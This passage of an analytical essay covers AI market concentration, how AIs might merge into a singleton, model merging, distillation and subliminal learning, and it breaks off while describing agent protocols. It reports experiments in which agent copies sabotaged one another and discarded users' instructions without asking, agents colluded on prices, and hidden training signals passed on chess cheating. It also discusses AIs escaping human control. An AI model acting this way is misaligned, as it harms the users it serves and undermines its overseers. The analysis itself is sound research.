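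However, firms can often reduce leaks. In Senyuta and Žigić's model, when firms can pay for protection, a high risk of imitation may lead them all to buy it, and the limit on the number of firms then applies again. AI labs have behaved rather like this. They shared their findings on model design quite freely until the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and became much more secretive once competition grew fierce.

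Even without leaks, cheaper chips and more efficient methods reduce what followers must spend to match capabilities that another firm has already reached. Whether this prevents a monopoly depends on whether customers will accept last year's capability. Suppose that half of a $100 billion market will, and that a good enough model costs $0.5 billion a year. That half has room for ten firms. The other half insists on the best model, which has a fixed cost of $20 billion, and has room for only one firm. The whole market then has eleven firms and an HHI of 2,750, but one firm makes all of the most capable systems. The ten followers may matter little to someone who cares mainly about who controls the most powerful AI.

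### Feedback from use

A company with more customers may also find it easier to improve its product. The simplest reason is that it earns more from the same improvement. An improvement that costs $500 million and lets a provider charge each user $10 more a year pays for itself within a year if the provider has 70 million users, but not if it has 30 million. The leader makes the improvement and the follower doesn't, which gives the leader a better product and probably more users.

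Customers also supply data, such as corrections and ratings of answers. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) describes a threshold for this feedback loop, which depends on how much usage data improves a model relative to how quickly the data loses value. Below the threshold the market tends towards competition, and above it towards natural monopoly. The paper argues that the industry crosses the threshold as developers rely less on fixed public datasets and more on human feedback and machine-generated data. This theoretical result is plausible, but testing it requires measuring how much the data helps. Korinek and Vipra think user data is not the main source of improvement.

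They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that learning from data can favour the firm that is behind if the benefit of extra data shrinks quickly enough. Suppose each doubling of its data improves a model by the same amount. A leader with 10 billion recorded conversations adds 5 billion, while a follower with 1 billion adds 1 billion. The follower has doubled its data while the leader's has grown by only half, so the gap in model quality narrows even though the leader collected five times as much. To preserve its lead, the leader would have had to collect 10 billion, ten times as much as the follower.

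AI that does AI research could produce a much stronger loop. If a lab has a better model for internal use than its competitors have, it can develop the next one faster, and then the one after that. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop and cite as early evidence that AI was already writing more than a quarter of Google's new code in 2024. The lead keeps growing only if further progress doesn't get harder too quickly, and nobody knows whether it will. The loop also works best for a lab that keeps its best model to itself, because competitors who can rent the model can use it for their own research. A lab might therefore give up some sales to stay ahead, and its market share would then understate its lead.

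### Owning the suppliers and the shops

Vertical integration means one company owns several stages of production, such as the chips, the data centre, the model and the office software that uses the model. Korinek and Vipra give Google and Microsoft as examples. Google designs its own AI chips and puts its models into Gmail. Microsoft invested close to $14 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider, which gave Microsoft leverage over OpenAI as it was starting to compete with OpenAI's models.

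Vertical integration can be good for customers. If computing costs $1 and a cloud company and an AI company each add 50 per cent, the customer pays $2.25. A single owner that adds 50 per cent once charges $1.50. But an independent AI company that rents its computing from this owner pays $1.50 before adding its own markup. If the owner charged the public $1.40, it would still make a profit, while the independent company would lose money on every sale at that price. This can happen even if the owner never refuses to supply the independent company and the company's product is compatible with everything else.

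Owning a popular product can also protect a company from rivals. *Is market power in AI inevitable?* includes a summary of Gans's survey of these questions, written by the AI model Claude at his request. According to the summary, a startup with better AI may still struggle to displace worse AI that is part of a platform with strong network effects. The OECD also warns that an AI company can favour large established firms by giving only some customers access to its most capable models.

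### What interoperability changes

Protocols that let agents exchange messages do not lower the cost of training a model. They could still let the market support more firms if connected agents are useful enough that customers spend more on them. In the entry model, an increase in spending from $100 billion to $125 billion is enough to support a fifth firm when F is $5 billion.

Interoperability could also help small developers find customers. *Beyond Monoliths* (2025) argues that specialised models often do better in their own fields but fail in the market because users prefer a single interface. It proposes a system that sends each request to the model that suits it best, so that a developer can compete without paying for a model that does everything. This would weaken the economies of scope. But developers would depend on whoever runs the routing system, and an owner with its own models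 might not send requests to the best one.

Portability weakens the advantage suppliers get from customers' reluctance to switch. Korinek and Vipra recommend common standards for the interfaces through which business software uses AI models, because these would make switching easier. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies a company that gets better at adapting one supplier's model with experience. This favours the current supplier, but much less if the company can apply that experience to a competitor's model.

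However, by making switching easier, portability could keep prices low but reduce the number of companies, contrary to its supporters' hopes. If four firms share a $100 billion market equally, each needs a margin of 20 per cent on its $25 billion of revenue to cover a fixed cost of $5 billion. If easier switching increases competition and cuts margins to 10 per cent, all four lose money, while two firms with $50 billion each would just break even. The OECD adds that common standards may also strengthen an early leader if products and services grow up around its technology.

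Platform access lets independent AI companies get around an integrated competitor's control of apps and operating systems, but it doesn't get them chips or cheaper computing.

Sharing learned content affects fixed costs most directly, because it lets one firm use what another has paid to develop. Companies also have the most reason to resist it. Korinek and Vipra suggest compulsory sharing of research results to counter the intelligence feedback loop, except where openness would be dangerous. The usual objection is that firms will invest less if they have to share. In Senyuta and Žigić's model, if two firms each receive half of the other's improvements, both cut their spending on quality by two-thirds, but their products end up only about 13 per cent worse because each firm also benefits from the other's work.

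If only one supplier of leading models remained, a rule that forced it to connect with everyone might achieve less than it seemed to. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, take market power in AI as given and study how it affects the businesses that buy from the supplier. A monopolist typically charges them both for access and for each use, and if a regulator caps one of these fees, the monopolist makes up the money through the other.

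## The view that cooperation between AIs could itself produce a singleton

Economic arguments about compatibility and scale treat AI systems as products competing for customers. The computer engineer Wei Dai has argued since 2008 that this leaves out what the systems might do with each other. If AIs can cooperate much more easily than people can, they may have little reason to stay separate. A world of many AIs could turn into a singleton, with one decision-making agency at the top, even if none of them had dominated a market or won a war. If Dai is right, better cooperation between AIs from different makers could produce the singleton that supporters of interoperability hope to prevent.

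### Merging

Two companies that want to work together can trade or merge. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each hides what it knows. A merger avoids some of these problems, but the merged firm's staff have their own aims, so they need supervision. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, argued that AIs could merge without this problem. They would jointly build a third AI whose goal was a weighted average of their own goals, check it during construction, and hand over all their information and property to it.

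Suppose AI A controls $60 billion of resources, AI B controls $40 billion, and each wants the whole $100 billion for its own goal. If they fight, A has a 60 per cent chance of winning, and the fighting destroys $20 billion. A can expect 0.6 × $80 billion = $48 billion from a fight, and B can expect $32 billion. If they instead build a successor that spends $58 billion on A's goal and $42 billion on B's, each gets $10 billion more than it could expect from fighting.

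A treaty with the same split might not last. If A's chance of winning rises to 90 per cent next year, A can expect $72 billion from a fight, which is more than the treaty gives it. B would then expect only $8 billion. If B foresees this, it will prefer to fight now. A merger avoids the problem because A would no longer exist as a separate party that could break the agreement.

Dai's weighted average is harder to get right than a fixed split. If each extra dollar spent on a goal advanced it by the same amount, the successor would spend all $100 billion on whichever goal had the higher weighted return, and the other party would get nothing. To avoid this, A and B could write a fixed split into the successor's goal.

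Each party would have to verify that the successor will pursue the agreed goal. Dai expects this to be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running, because both parties can watch the construction. Each would also have to verify that the other had handed over all its resources. If B secretly kept $10 billion, the successor would spend 42 per cent of the remaining $90 billion on B's goal, which would get $47.8 billion in total instead of $42 billion.

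AIs that can modify themselves could instead all adopt the same combined goal, perhaps with a trusted third party to check that they had. Dai noted that this process might stop before it produced a singleton, because once only two groups were left, there would be no third party to check them.

AIs may also be able to cooperate without merging if they can read each other's code. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, discuss this for the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, though both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Suppose each player is a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and betrays it otherwise. Neither side can then gain by switching to a different program, so they cooperate even if they play only once.

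All of this depends on AIs being able to inspect one another, and nobody can yet read a modern AI's goals from its code. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* (2023) compares this to people coordinating by looking at each other's MRI scans. A neural network may not contain any explicit goal that could be averaged with another AI's. AIs would also find it hard to test a copy of another AI in a closed environment, for the same reasons that people do.

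Dai replied that AIs without explicit goals could still negotiate and build a successor with compromise values. He also expects self-improving AIs to end up with explicit goals, because such goals protect against manipulation and make coordination easier. But the parties would need to check the successor's values, and today's developers can't reliably do that even for their own systems. Merging therefore probably requires much better methods of inspection.

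Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, accepts that AIs may eventually coordinate far better than people. But he points out that present AIs can't merge, and he expects their ability to coordinate to grow gradually. If so, power would also concentrate gradually, and people could notice the harm and pull back. He also expects AIs with different values to keep using law and trade, because even a powerful party usually loses less that way than by going to war.

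A gradual start could still end in a single agent. Barnett expects people to hand over control while AIs are only modestly better than humans at coordinating, so people would not control any later merger. A merger would also be harder to reverse than a treaty, because the original parties would no longer exist.

Hanson suggested that people could live safely among far more capable machines if the machines kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected human property. In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Dai replies that AIs able to merge would not need such laws. He adds that an AI people can shut down or alter probably couldn't merge with one they can't. Developers who keep control of their AI might therefore exclude it from valuable cooperation, which would give them a commercial reason to loosen that control.

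People could lose control to AIs even if the AIs never merge and no singleton forms. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo notes that the Spanish conquistadors conquered other peoples while fighting one another. AIs could do the same.

### Copies of one AI instead of a workforce

AIs wouldn't need to merge if they were copies of one another from the start. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), Dai argues that companies stop growing mainly because people are expensive to coordinate. Employees hide information, compete for status and need monitoring, and these costs rise faster than the number of employees. Most of these costs would disappear if all the workers were copies of an AGI (an AI that can do most of what people can) that served the chief executive faithfully.

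For example, suppose each worker adds $100,000 a year to a firm's profits, but each pair of workers costs it $20 a year in friction. The 5,000th worker forms 4,999 new pairs, which cost about $100,000, so the firm stops growing there. If AI cuts the cost per pair to $2, the firm can grow to 50,000 workers, and if the cost falls to zero, there is no limit to its size.

Dai sees no efficiency reason why copies of one AI shouldn't run the whole economy. He thinks some countries may realise this, nationalise their productive resources and put them under one AI, which might answer to a supreme leader or a small group. Countries that refused would fall behind unless they had some other advantage.

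Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, found the argument compelling for AIs that reliably do what their principal intends, but he raised another problem. In his experience of large companies, he hadn't been at odds with the company's aims, but its plan was too large and complex to understand easily. Copies with identical values would still have to explain such a plan to one another.

Dai answered that each division could run almost as a separate company, with a chief executive who stepped in only where coordination was worthwhile. Shah worried that without competition it would be harder to tell which divisions were doing well, but Dai thought separate accounts could show this. Shah came to agree that conflicting aims are the larger problem. Dai remained somewhat unsure, because Hanson had said that even agents with perfectly matched values can coordinate badly.

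Experiments with current AIs suggest that the problems Shah described are real. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), swarms of 10 to 80 agents running the same model had 12 hours to build a computer game together. With two older models, the proportion of code changes accepted into the shared program fell steeply as the swarm grew. Agents running two newer models avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. Only agents running the newest model, Sonnet 5, shared substantial amounts of code and still had a high proportion of their changes accepted. Putting one agent in charge as chief executive made little difference.

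Anthropic also gave groups of four agents a decision in which each agent held some of the important facts. Groups running Mythos 5 chose the best option about 85 per cent of the time, while groups running other models did so 17 to 36 per cent of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Matching values were not enough for good coordination. However, the gap between models suggests that the problem may shrink, and the single agent's success supports Dai's view that one decision-maker can avoid a lot of waste.

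Copies of one model can also come into conflict if they have different instructions. Anthropic told three copies to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. With every model tested, the agents began sabotaging one another. Most runs with the two older models ended by force or never settled, while 98 per cent of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which version performed best, and the losers gave up on their users' instructions. This was a crude form of the compromise Dai describes, made without asking the users.

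### Coordination as a service

The same AI could also work for many companies with different owners. In *Six AI Risk/Strategy Ideas*, Dai (2019) imagines a provider that offers "coordination as a service". The provider promises that any company that hires its AI as chief executive will coordinate efficiently, and in some fair way, with every other company that has done the same.

Suppose a supplier will sell a part for anything above $80 and a manufacturer will pay up to $100. Human negotiators may bluff about these limits until the deal collapses. Two copies of the provider's AI could tell each other the true figures and settle on $90. Each additional company that uses the AI gives the others one more partner to deal with this way. Dai thinks the provider could use this network effect to build a monopoly that would be very hard to break.

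An open protocol between AI providers wouldn't necessarily remove this advantage. It would let the supplier's AI send an offer to a manufacturer that uses a different provider, but it wouldn't ensure that the offer was honest. Each side would also need a way to verify what the other told it. Without one, the largest provider would keep its network effect.

Easy coordination can therefore make a market more or less concentrated, depending on who can use it. Connecting 50 businesses directly to one another takes 1,225 links, while connecting each to a common hub takes only 50. Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, assume the hub is a shared protocol. They predict that small specialist firms will then take over much of the work of large ones, especially where knowledge changes quickly and customers can move their records easily. *Going Headless?* (2026) similarly predicts that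 customers will become less willing to pay for the parts of an AI product that an agent can easily assemble from other suppliers.

Klein and Wieczorek founded a company in this field, so they have a stake in the prediction. They say the prediction fails if the protocol becomes a proprietary gatekeeper, or if checking the work becomes too costly when many firms contribute to one task. If one provider owns the hub, the same 50 links leave every business dependent on it. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, likewise expect the effects of AI agents to depend on whether they operate within platforms or across them.

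Companies might hesitate to hire an AI chief executive that also runs their competitors. If they did hire one, their customers could suffer, since the most profitable way for rivals to coordinate is often to raise prices. Anthropic put between three and eight agents in a simulated market and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct communication, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public listings board. Eight equal sellers have an HHI of only 1,250, so it would be hard to tell from the index that they were acting as one. Competition authorities can prosecute an agreement to fix prices, but proving a case against sellers that only watch each other's prices is much harder.

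### Dependence on one shared service

Dai's fourth argument concerns a future, associated with the researcher Eric Drexler, in which AI consists of many specialised services rather than one general agent. Many of these services might be natural monopolies in their niches, and many others might rely on the same low-level service. If so, Dai argues, whoever can alter the low-level service could gain a decisive strategic advantage by redirecting everything that depends on it, even if the AIs do not cooperate.

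For example, an AI travel agent, a hospital's scheduling system and a bank's fraud detector might come from different makers but all use the same service to interpret documents. A small change to that service could affect what all three do. Even fierce competition among the makers might give them no protection against such a change.

Redirecting these systems would be much harder than breaking them. The altered service would have to steer thousands of different tasks towards one purpose, and make enough progress before anyone noticed and replaced it. Open interoperability would make replacing it easier, because a hospital could switch more quickly to another service that followed the same rules. The hospital could also check important results against a second supplier. But if everyone used the same software to connect, that software might become another shared weakness.

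Dai adds that several low-level services could give their controllers this power at the same time. It is unclear whether that would make the world safer, because the controllers might block one another or each might rush to act first.

### Local knowledge and central control

A central planner would need an enormous amount of knowledge, and the economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that much of it is local and hard to put into words, so the people on the spot have to make the decisions. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens this case against central planning in two ways. It can turn local knowledge into data or a trained model that a headquarters can own, and it lets the headquarters process much more information.

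In their model, local managers and a headquarters each decide how much effort to invest in a business. Owning the assets gives a manager more reason to invest, because she has something to fall back on if she and the headquarters fall out. Central ownership allows better coordination. If only the manager can hold the local knowledge, she should own the assets, as Hayek would expect. If the knowledge can move to the headquarters, central ownership is better whenever:

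λ > (N/K) × [1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)]

N is the number of local businesses and K is the number whose information the headquarters can process. λ is the factor by which coordination raises the value of extra effort. α is the share of that effort's uncoordinated value that a manager could get without the headquarters.

In a chain of 100 cafés with α = 0.2, a headquarters that can process information from 50 of them meets the condition only if λ is above about 2.4, which would be a very large gain from coordination. If it can process information from all 100, λ only has to be above about 1.2. With λ = 1.5, the condition holds once it can handle 81 cafés.

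Retailing has already moved in this direction. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to direct when its shops baked and when they handed out free samples. Walmart later let its head office decide what each store would stock. The four largest US retailers' share of sales rose from less than 15 per cent in the 1970s to more than 40 per cent. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite research linking greater concentration to spending on information technology, but caution that past trends may not predict the effects of more powerful AI. Most of this evidence concerns ordinary software, so it supports the general mechanism better than it supports any forecast about AI.

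Knowledge can also move from headquarters to local businesses. A café owner who could get the headquarters' expertise as a trained model might no longer need the headquarters. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept this, but expect central ownership to win where the businesses depend heavily on one another. Local control may also last where decisions can't wait for a distant computer, or where unusual cases leave too little data to learn from.

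### Political and legal limits

Governments may not allow companies to grow to their most efficient size. Shah doubted that AI would let companies take over the economy, because existing institutions already stop them from gaining too much power. Dai replied that existing monopolies in different industries might be allowed to merge, since this arguably wouldn't lessen competition or create a new monopoly. The HHI, a measure of market concentration, would be 10,000 in each industry before and after the merger. Shah guessed that courts would apply the spirit of the law, but said he would want to ask a lawyer or social scientist.

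Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list other legal limits, including privacy rules that block large pools of data and requirements for human oversight in fields such as medicine. Requiring interoperability and data portability could also help small firms enter the market. Such laws can keep an economy decentralized even if central control would be more efficient.

Shah was more worried about governments. He thought central control might be acceptable if voters could still remove those in charge, but dangerous if a government used AI propaganda to win every election. Dai doubted that democratic resistance would be enough, because countries that stayed decentralised might lose economic and military power. He recalled that many people in the West supported central planning when the Soviet economy seemed likely to overtake theirs, though he acknowledged that this example also showed the risk of predicting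 the future from theory. Shah agreed that military competition would push countries to centralise, but was less convinced that economic competition would, since being less efficient doesn't make a country disappear.

An AI in charge of a national economy would not be a singleton if other countries remained independent. Two such AIs would face the same choice as A and B, and could avoid a war by building a joint successor. Each would have to be sure that the other had not held back any assets, which is difficult when those assets include secret weapons and copies of the AI itself.

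## Whether AI systems can share what they have learned

In 2008 Yudkowsky argued that one AI could not easily use what another had learned. Two AIs that each saw an apple for the first time would form their own concepts of it and build further ideas on those concepts. Their thoughts would in effect be in different languages, even if the same programmers had built both on the same design. Hanson expected AI designs to converge on a few standards, which would make sharing easier. If he was right, followers could adopt a leader's skills, and it would be hard for one project to pull far ahead.

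Today's language models are neural networks, which store what they have learned in weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Averaging the weights of two networks can lose what both have learned, even when they have the same design and the same knowledge, because training doesn't fix which weight does which job. Suppose two tiny networks predict flight delays from rain and wind. In the first, one internal unit responds to rain and adds 10 minutes, while another responds to wind and adds 2. The second network is the same except that the two units are swapped. Both networks predict a 10-minute delay on a rainy day without wind, and a 2-minute delay on a windy day without rain. Averaging their weights gives two units that each respond half to rain and half to wind, so the combined network predicts 6 minutes on both days.

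There are several ways around this problem, and they differ in how much the two systems need to have in common:

| Channel | What the receiving system gets | What the systems need in common |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging weights | A lasting change to its weights | Usually the same original model |
| Passing internal states | The other system's processing of one text | The same model, or a trained translator |
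| Distillation | A lasting change, from training on the other system's outputs | A language or other output format |
| Plain text | A message to use in the current task | A language |

### Averaging weights

Developers often take one general model and train copies of it for different purposes. The copies start with identical weights, so their units mostly keep the same jobs. To merge them, a developer works out how far each copy has moved from the original, averages the changes, and adds a multiple c of the average back:

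merged weights = original + c × average of (copy − original)

Merging models takes no further training, but the gains are usually small. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) took four open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) and 12 public specialised copies of each. They used six methods to merge random selections of 2 to 12 copies, then tested the merged models on 16 benchmarks. Only the oldest and simplest method, which adds up the changes much as described above, reliably beat the original model, generally by less than 1 per cent.

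Merging can also fail badly. If one copy has raised a weight by 3 and another has lowered it by 3, the average change is zero, and the merged model loses what both copies learned in that weight. *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (Lee, Eo and colleagues, 2026) measures this interference by the variance of the changes, which is 9 in this case. If the changes were +3 and +1, it would be only 1. In the paper's tests, averaging a mathematics specialist and a programming specialist built on the same Qwen model produced a model that solved 5.8 per cent of a set of maths problems, compared with 53.6 and 41.4 per cent for the specialists. Seven of the 22 merges studied performed far worse than the original model.

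Their repair method averages the changes first and then discards the small ones, which are more likely to be noise. That brought the maths score back to 30.2 per cent, still lower than either specialist's. They also found that interference grew as the specialists kept learning. At a fixed learning rate, their warning score rose roughly with the square root of the amount of training text, so four times as much text would roughly double it. Training at a higher learning rate made each specialist better at its own subject but ruined the merge. Two compatible systems can therefore become incompatible because each has learned more.

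Merging models with different origins requires matching their units first. In the delay example, this means swapping the second network's units before averaging. *Transport and Merge* (2026) approximately matches the units of models with different designs by comparing how their neurons respond to the same inputs. It improved small models for specialised fields and for languages with little training text by merging in knowledge from larger ones.

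All of these methods require the other model's weights. A company that only sells access to its model keeps the weights private, so merging does little for a competitor unless the leading company agrees to share them.

### Passing internal states

A language model computes a set of numbers for each token it processes and stores them in a KV cache, which it uses to generate later tokens. Copies of one model can use each other's caches directly, while different models generally need some form of alignment, as *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) explains. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) describes a method that doesn't require training a translator, but it works only between models whose caches have the same dimensions, such as two sizes of Qwen3.

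Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, trained a separate network to convert one model's cache and blend it into a different model's. They trained it on 500,000 general examples and left both models unchanged. The receiver, Qwen3-0.6B, then answered multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks. Its average accuracy rose from 37.0 per cent alone to 48.0 per cent with the cache of the sender, Qwen2.5-0.5B, another small model. When the sender wrote out its analysis as text instead, the receiver reached 42.6 per cent and took two to four times as long.

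Only about 1.5 points of that 11-point gain came from using a different model as the sender. Training the receiver on the same examples without a sender brought it to 41.5 per cent, and connecting it to a second copy of itself brought it to 46.4 per cent.

Other checks suggest caution. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) points out that a cache can change the receiver's behaviour without the receiver using anything specific in it. *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* (2026) found that even meaningless changes, such as reordering the answer options or supplying a message about a different question, sometimes turn a wrong answer into a right one. It measured how much a perfect selector could gain by choosing the better of the receiver's original and changed answers to each question. In all seven groups of tests, the selector gained less from meaningless changes than from real text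 messages, but in four of them it gained more from meaningless changes than from Cache-to-Cache.

A translator can still do well at a narrower task. In *KV Cache Translation across Heterogeneous Large Language Models*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) had one model read a passage, then translated its cache for a second model, which answered questions about the passage. Across pairs of Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, accuracy averaged 57.6 per cent, or 95 per cent of what the second model achieved by reading the passage itself. Choosing where to insert the translation is hard because errors inserted in an early layer grow as they pass through the later ones, while a late insertion leaves the model few layers in which to correct them.

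That result counts against the strongest version of Yudkowsky's claim, because a trained network can translate between models that developed separately. But the second model received only the first model's reading of one passage, which it could have read for itself, and it retained nothing afterwards. In the airline example from the first section, the traveller's agent would have to go back to the airline's model for every new connection.

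Translators are also large, and many may be needed. The one for Fu and colleagues' small pair of models has 478 million parameters, compared with 596 million in the receiver. *Latent Cache Flow* (2026) compresses the caches to reduce this overhead. If each direction between each pair needs its own translator, ten models need 90. A common format would need only 20, because each model would need one translator into the format and one out of it. However, when Lee, Song and colleagues tested an earlier method that used a common format, it scored 14 per cent on translations from Llama to Gemma, while their own direct translator scored 43 per cent. They were comparing a competing method with their own, so this is only moderate evidence against a shared standard.

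### Distillation

Distillation requires the two models to have much less in common, because the student model trains on the teacher model's outputs. The maker of the traveller's agent could ask the airline's agent about a million possible connections and train its own agent on the answers. The student can have any internal design, and the change to its weights lasts. It learns faster if it also trains on the probability the teacher assigned to each possible next token, but the two models then have to share at least part of their token vocabulary.

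Some of what models pass to each other this way is not visible in the text. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. They told a teacher model to be obsessed with something, such as cats, and then had it continue sequences of numbers like "845, 778, 982". Student models trained only on the numbers sometimes developed the same preference. This effect, called subliminal learning, resembles the private language that Yudkowsky described, since the numbers mean nothing to an outsider. In the original experiments, it appeared only when teacher and student came from the same base model.

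Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, found the same limit with a skill. They trained a Qwen model to count letters in strings of words, raising its accuracy from 27.3 to 95.2 per cent. It then answered 11,000 unrelated requests, and they removed anything to do with counting or spelling. A fresh copy of the same Qwen model trained on those answers rose to 59.8 per cent. A Nemotron model trained on Qwen's answers to unrelated requests scored 9.5 per cent, about the same as before. Nemotron could learn to count letters, since it reached 80.9 per cent when they trained it on the task directly.

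Later experiments conflict on whether a shared base is necessary. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained students on a million number sequences from a Qwen model that preferred cats. A Qwen student named the cat as its favourite in 57 to 80 per cent of answers, while a Llama student did so in a few per cent, up from none in 1,000.

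*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports thousands of trials on small models, counting how often a student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any comparison student did. This happened in 97 per cent of trials when teacher and student were the same model, with a median rise of 35.3 percentage points, and in 14 per cent of trials when they were models of different designs, with a median rise of 2.5 points. Transfer through number sequences therefore does not require a shared base model, but it is far weaker without one.

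Training on the teacher's probabilities worked much better across different models, passing on a preference for bears in 26 of 30 pairs. But the teacher assigns probabilities to animal names even where the text never mentions an animal. When Tang and colleagues removed those names from the training signal, the effect dropped sharply. Much of what passed between different models was probably ordinary content that wasn't visible in the text.

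Subliminal learning can transfer faults as well as skills. Dubiński and colleagues steered a teacher model to cheat at chess, then trained copies of its base model on numbers the teacher produced. The copies tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the base model without this training. A company with many copies of one base model can easily spread skills among them, and may just as easily spread faults without noticing.

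A competitor can also learn a skill without hidden signals, by asking the leader's model to do the task and training on the answers. This makes distillation the main way a lasting skill can reach a rival without the leader's consent. In Senyuta and Žigić's model, such leaks determine how many firms can survive. At the price OpenAI charged in late 2024, about $1 for 100,000 tokens, a million answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost $10,000. That is far less than a training run that costs billions, though the follower would still need a good base model of its own, and a million answers might be far too few for a difficult skill.

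The terms of service of leading AI developers generally forbid customers from training competing models on their outputs. In early 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese developers of doing this. The bans are hard to enforce because a firm that collects a million answers for training can look much like a firm with a million customers. A contract with one customer also does not bind someone else who finds the answers published online.

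Leaders also have technical defences, such as returning text without the probabilities, which slows copying. Dubiński and colleagues taught a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then tried to pass this behaviour to student models through number sequences. Students trained on 90,000 sequences with probabilities showed the behaviour 23.5 per cent of the time. A student trained on 4.5 million sequences of text alone never exceeded 17 per cent. This defence is much weaker against a follower that asks about the task directly, because the answer itself is what the follower wants.

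### Plain text

Any two systems that can read the same language can exchange text, which is how most agents from different makers communicate. This is slow because the sender has to write one token at a time. In one of Fu and colleagues' tests, writing the message took 1.3 of the 1.6 seconds needed for each question. The message can also make the receiver less accurate. When the researchers swapped the two models' roles, the receiver's accuracy fell from 38.4 per cent alone to 32.1 per cent with the other model's written advice.

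*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) distinguishes between failures of the format, which may not hold the necessary information, of the sender, which may choose the wrong evidence, and of the recipient, which may misuse what it gets. For example, suppose the chance of missing a connection starts at 50 per cent, and two agents each look at some evidence and report a 60 per cent chance. If they saw the same weather forecast, the combined estimate is still 60 per cent. If one saw the forecast and the other saw an independent report of a late crew, each report multiplies the odds by 1.5, and the combined estimate is about 69 per cent. The recipient can't tell from the two numbers alone whether the agents used the same evidence.

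A greater limit is that describing a skill to another system rarely transfers it. Dubiński and colleagues gave the untrained Qwen model written instructions for counting letters. The best instructions raised its accuracy only from 27.3 to 29.8 per cent, and worked examples lowered it. Likewise, the airline's agent could explain in general terms how it judges connections, and the traveller's agent might still be hardly any better at judging them.

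### Who predicted this better

Yudkowsky and Hanson debated this in 2008, and later readers have reached opposite conclusions about who was right. In a detailed 2023 retrospective, one reviewer judged that Hanson was clearly right on this point. AI designs had converged on neural networks, and largely on one type, the transformer. Developers routinely reused parts of one network in another, and averaging worked for models with a common origin. The reviewer conceded that people, rather than AIs, were exchanging this content.

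Several commenters sided with Yudkowsky instead. They noted that developers mostly trained new models from scratch and discarded the old ones, and that the only practical way for two language models to learn from each other was to train on each other's outputs. Others replied that weight averaging also worked for language models, which drew the objection that it requires a shared origin, and most pairs of models don't have one. One commenter suggested that there was little to gain anyway, because models trained on mostly the same text have already learned mostly the same things.

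The experiments of 2025 and 2026 partly support both men's assessments. Yudkowsky was right that a shared design is not enough, since separately trained networks can't read each other's internal states without translation. But he expected translation to take immense work, and researchers now routinely train translators for small models. In their arguments, neither man gave much weight to distillation, which avoids the problem because it doesn't use the teacher model's internal states.

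### What would settle the question

The most useful test would start with a leading model that can do something no other model can. Competing teams would then try to copy the skill through each channel with fixed budgets, and the testers would measure how much of the gap they closed:

share recovered = (student after − student before) / (teacher − student before)

In the letter-counting experiment, the student built on the same base recovered about 48 per cent of the gain, or (59.8 − 27.3) / (95.2 − 27.3), while the Nemotron student recovered none. The test should include problems unlike those in the training data, because a copied skill may be narrower than the original. It should also compare the cost of copying the skill with that of developing it independently, and let the leader try to prevent the copying.

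If followers could recover 90 per cent of a leader's new skill within a few weeks by training on its outputs, at a hundredth of the original cost, the leader could not keep that skill to itself for long while selling access to it. If they needed the leader's weights or internal states, the leader could refuse to share them. Most experiments so far have used fairly small models and tasks such as letter counting and multiple-choice questions, so they are a poor guide to which case is closer to the truth. A lab could also prevent distillation by never selling access to its best model, since followers would then have no outputs to train on.

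## Whether advanced AI systems need to work with other makers' systems

An AI system that can't copy another system's skill can still use it by sending that system requests. The traveller's agent doesn't have to learn how the airline's agent evaluates connections if it can query that agent each time. Whether advanced systems will need such help depends on what they can do alone, what other makers' systems control, and what each request costs. Better AI may reduce the need for help in some of these respects but not in others.

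### How agents connect

Two protocols cover most of the steps. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects an agent to tools such as a database or a calendar. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, connects agents to each other. Unlike a tool, which carries out a defined operation, an agent can respond with questions, refuse a request, or work on it for hours.

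Suppose the traveller wants to move her Lisbon flight to the next day. Her agent would go through five steps:

1. It finds out what the airline's system can do. Under A2A, the airline publishes an "agent card", a file that lists its agent's skills, its web address and the proof of identity it requires. Under MCP, the traveller's agent connects to the airline's server and asks for a list of tools, each with a description and the inputs it needs.
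2. It shows that it has permission. Typically the traveller logs in with the airline, which gives her agent a digital token. The token might let the agent change a booking but not see her saved cards.
3. It sends the request. An MCP request names a tool and fills in the inputs, such as a booking number and a date. An A2A request opens a task, which the airline's agent can pause to ask whether she would accept a stop in Madrid.
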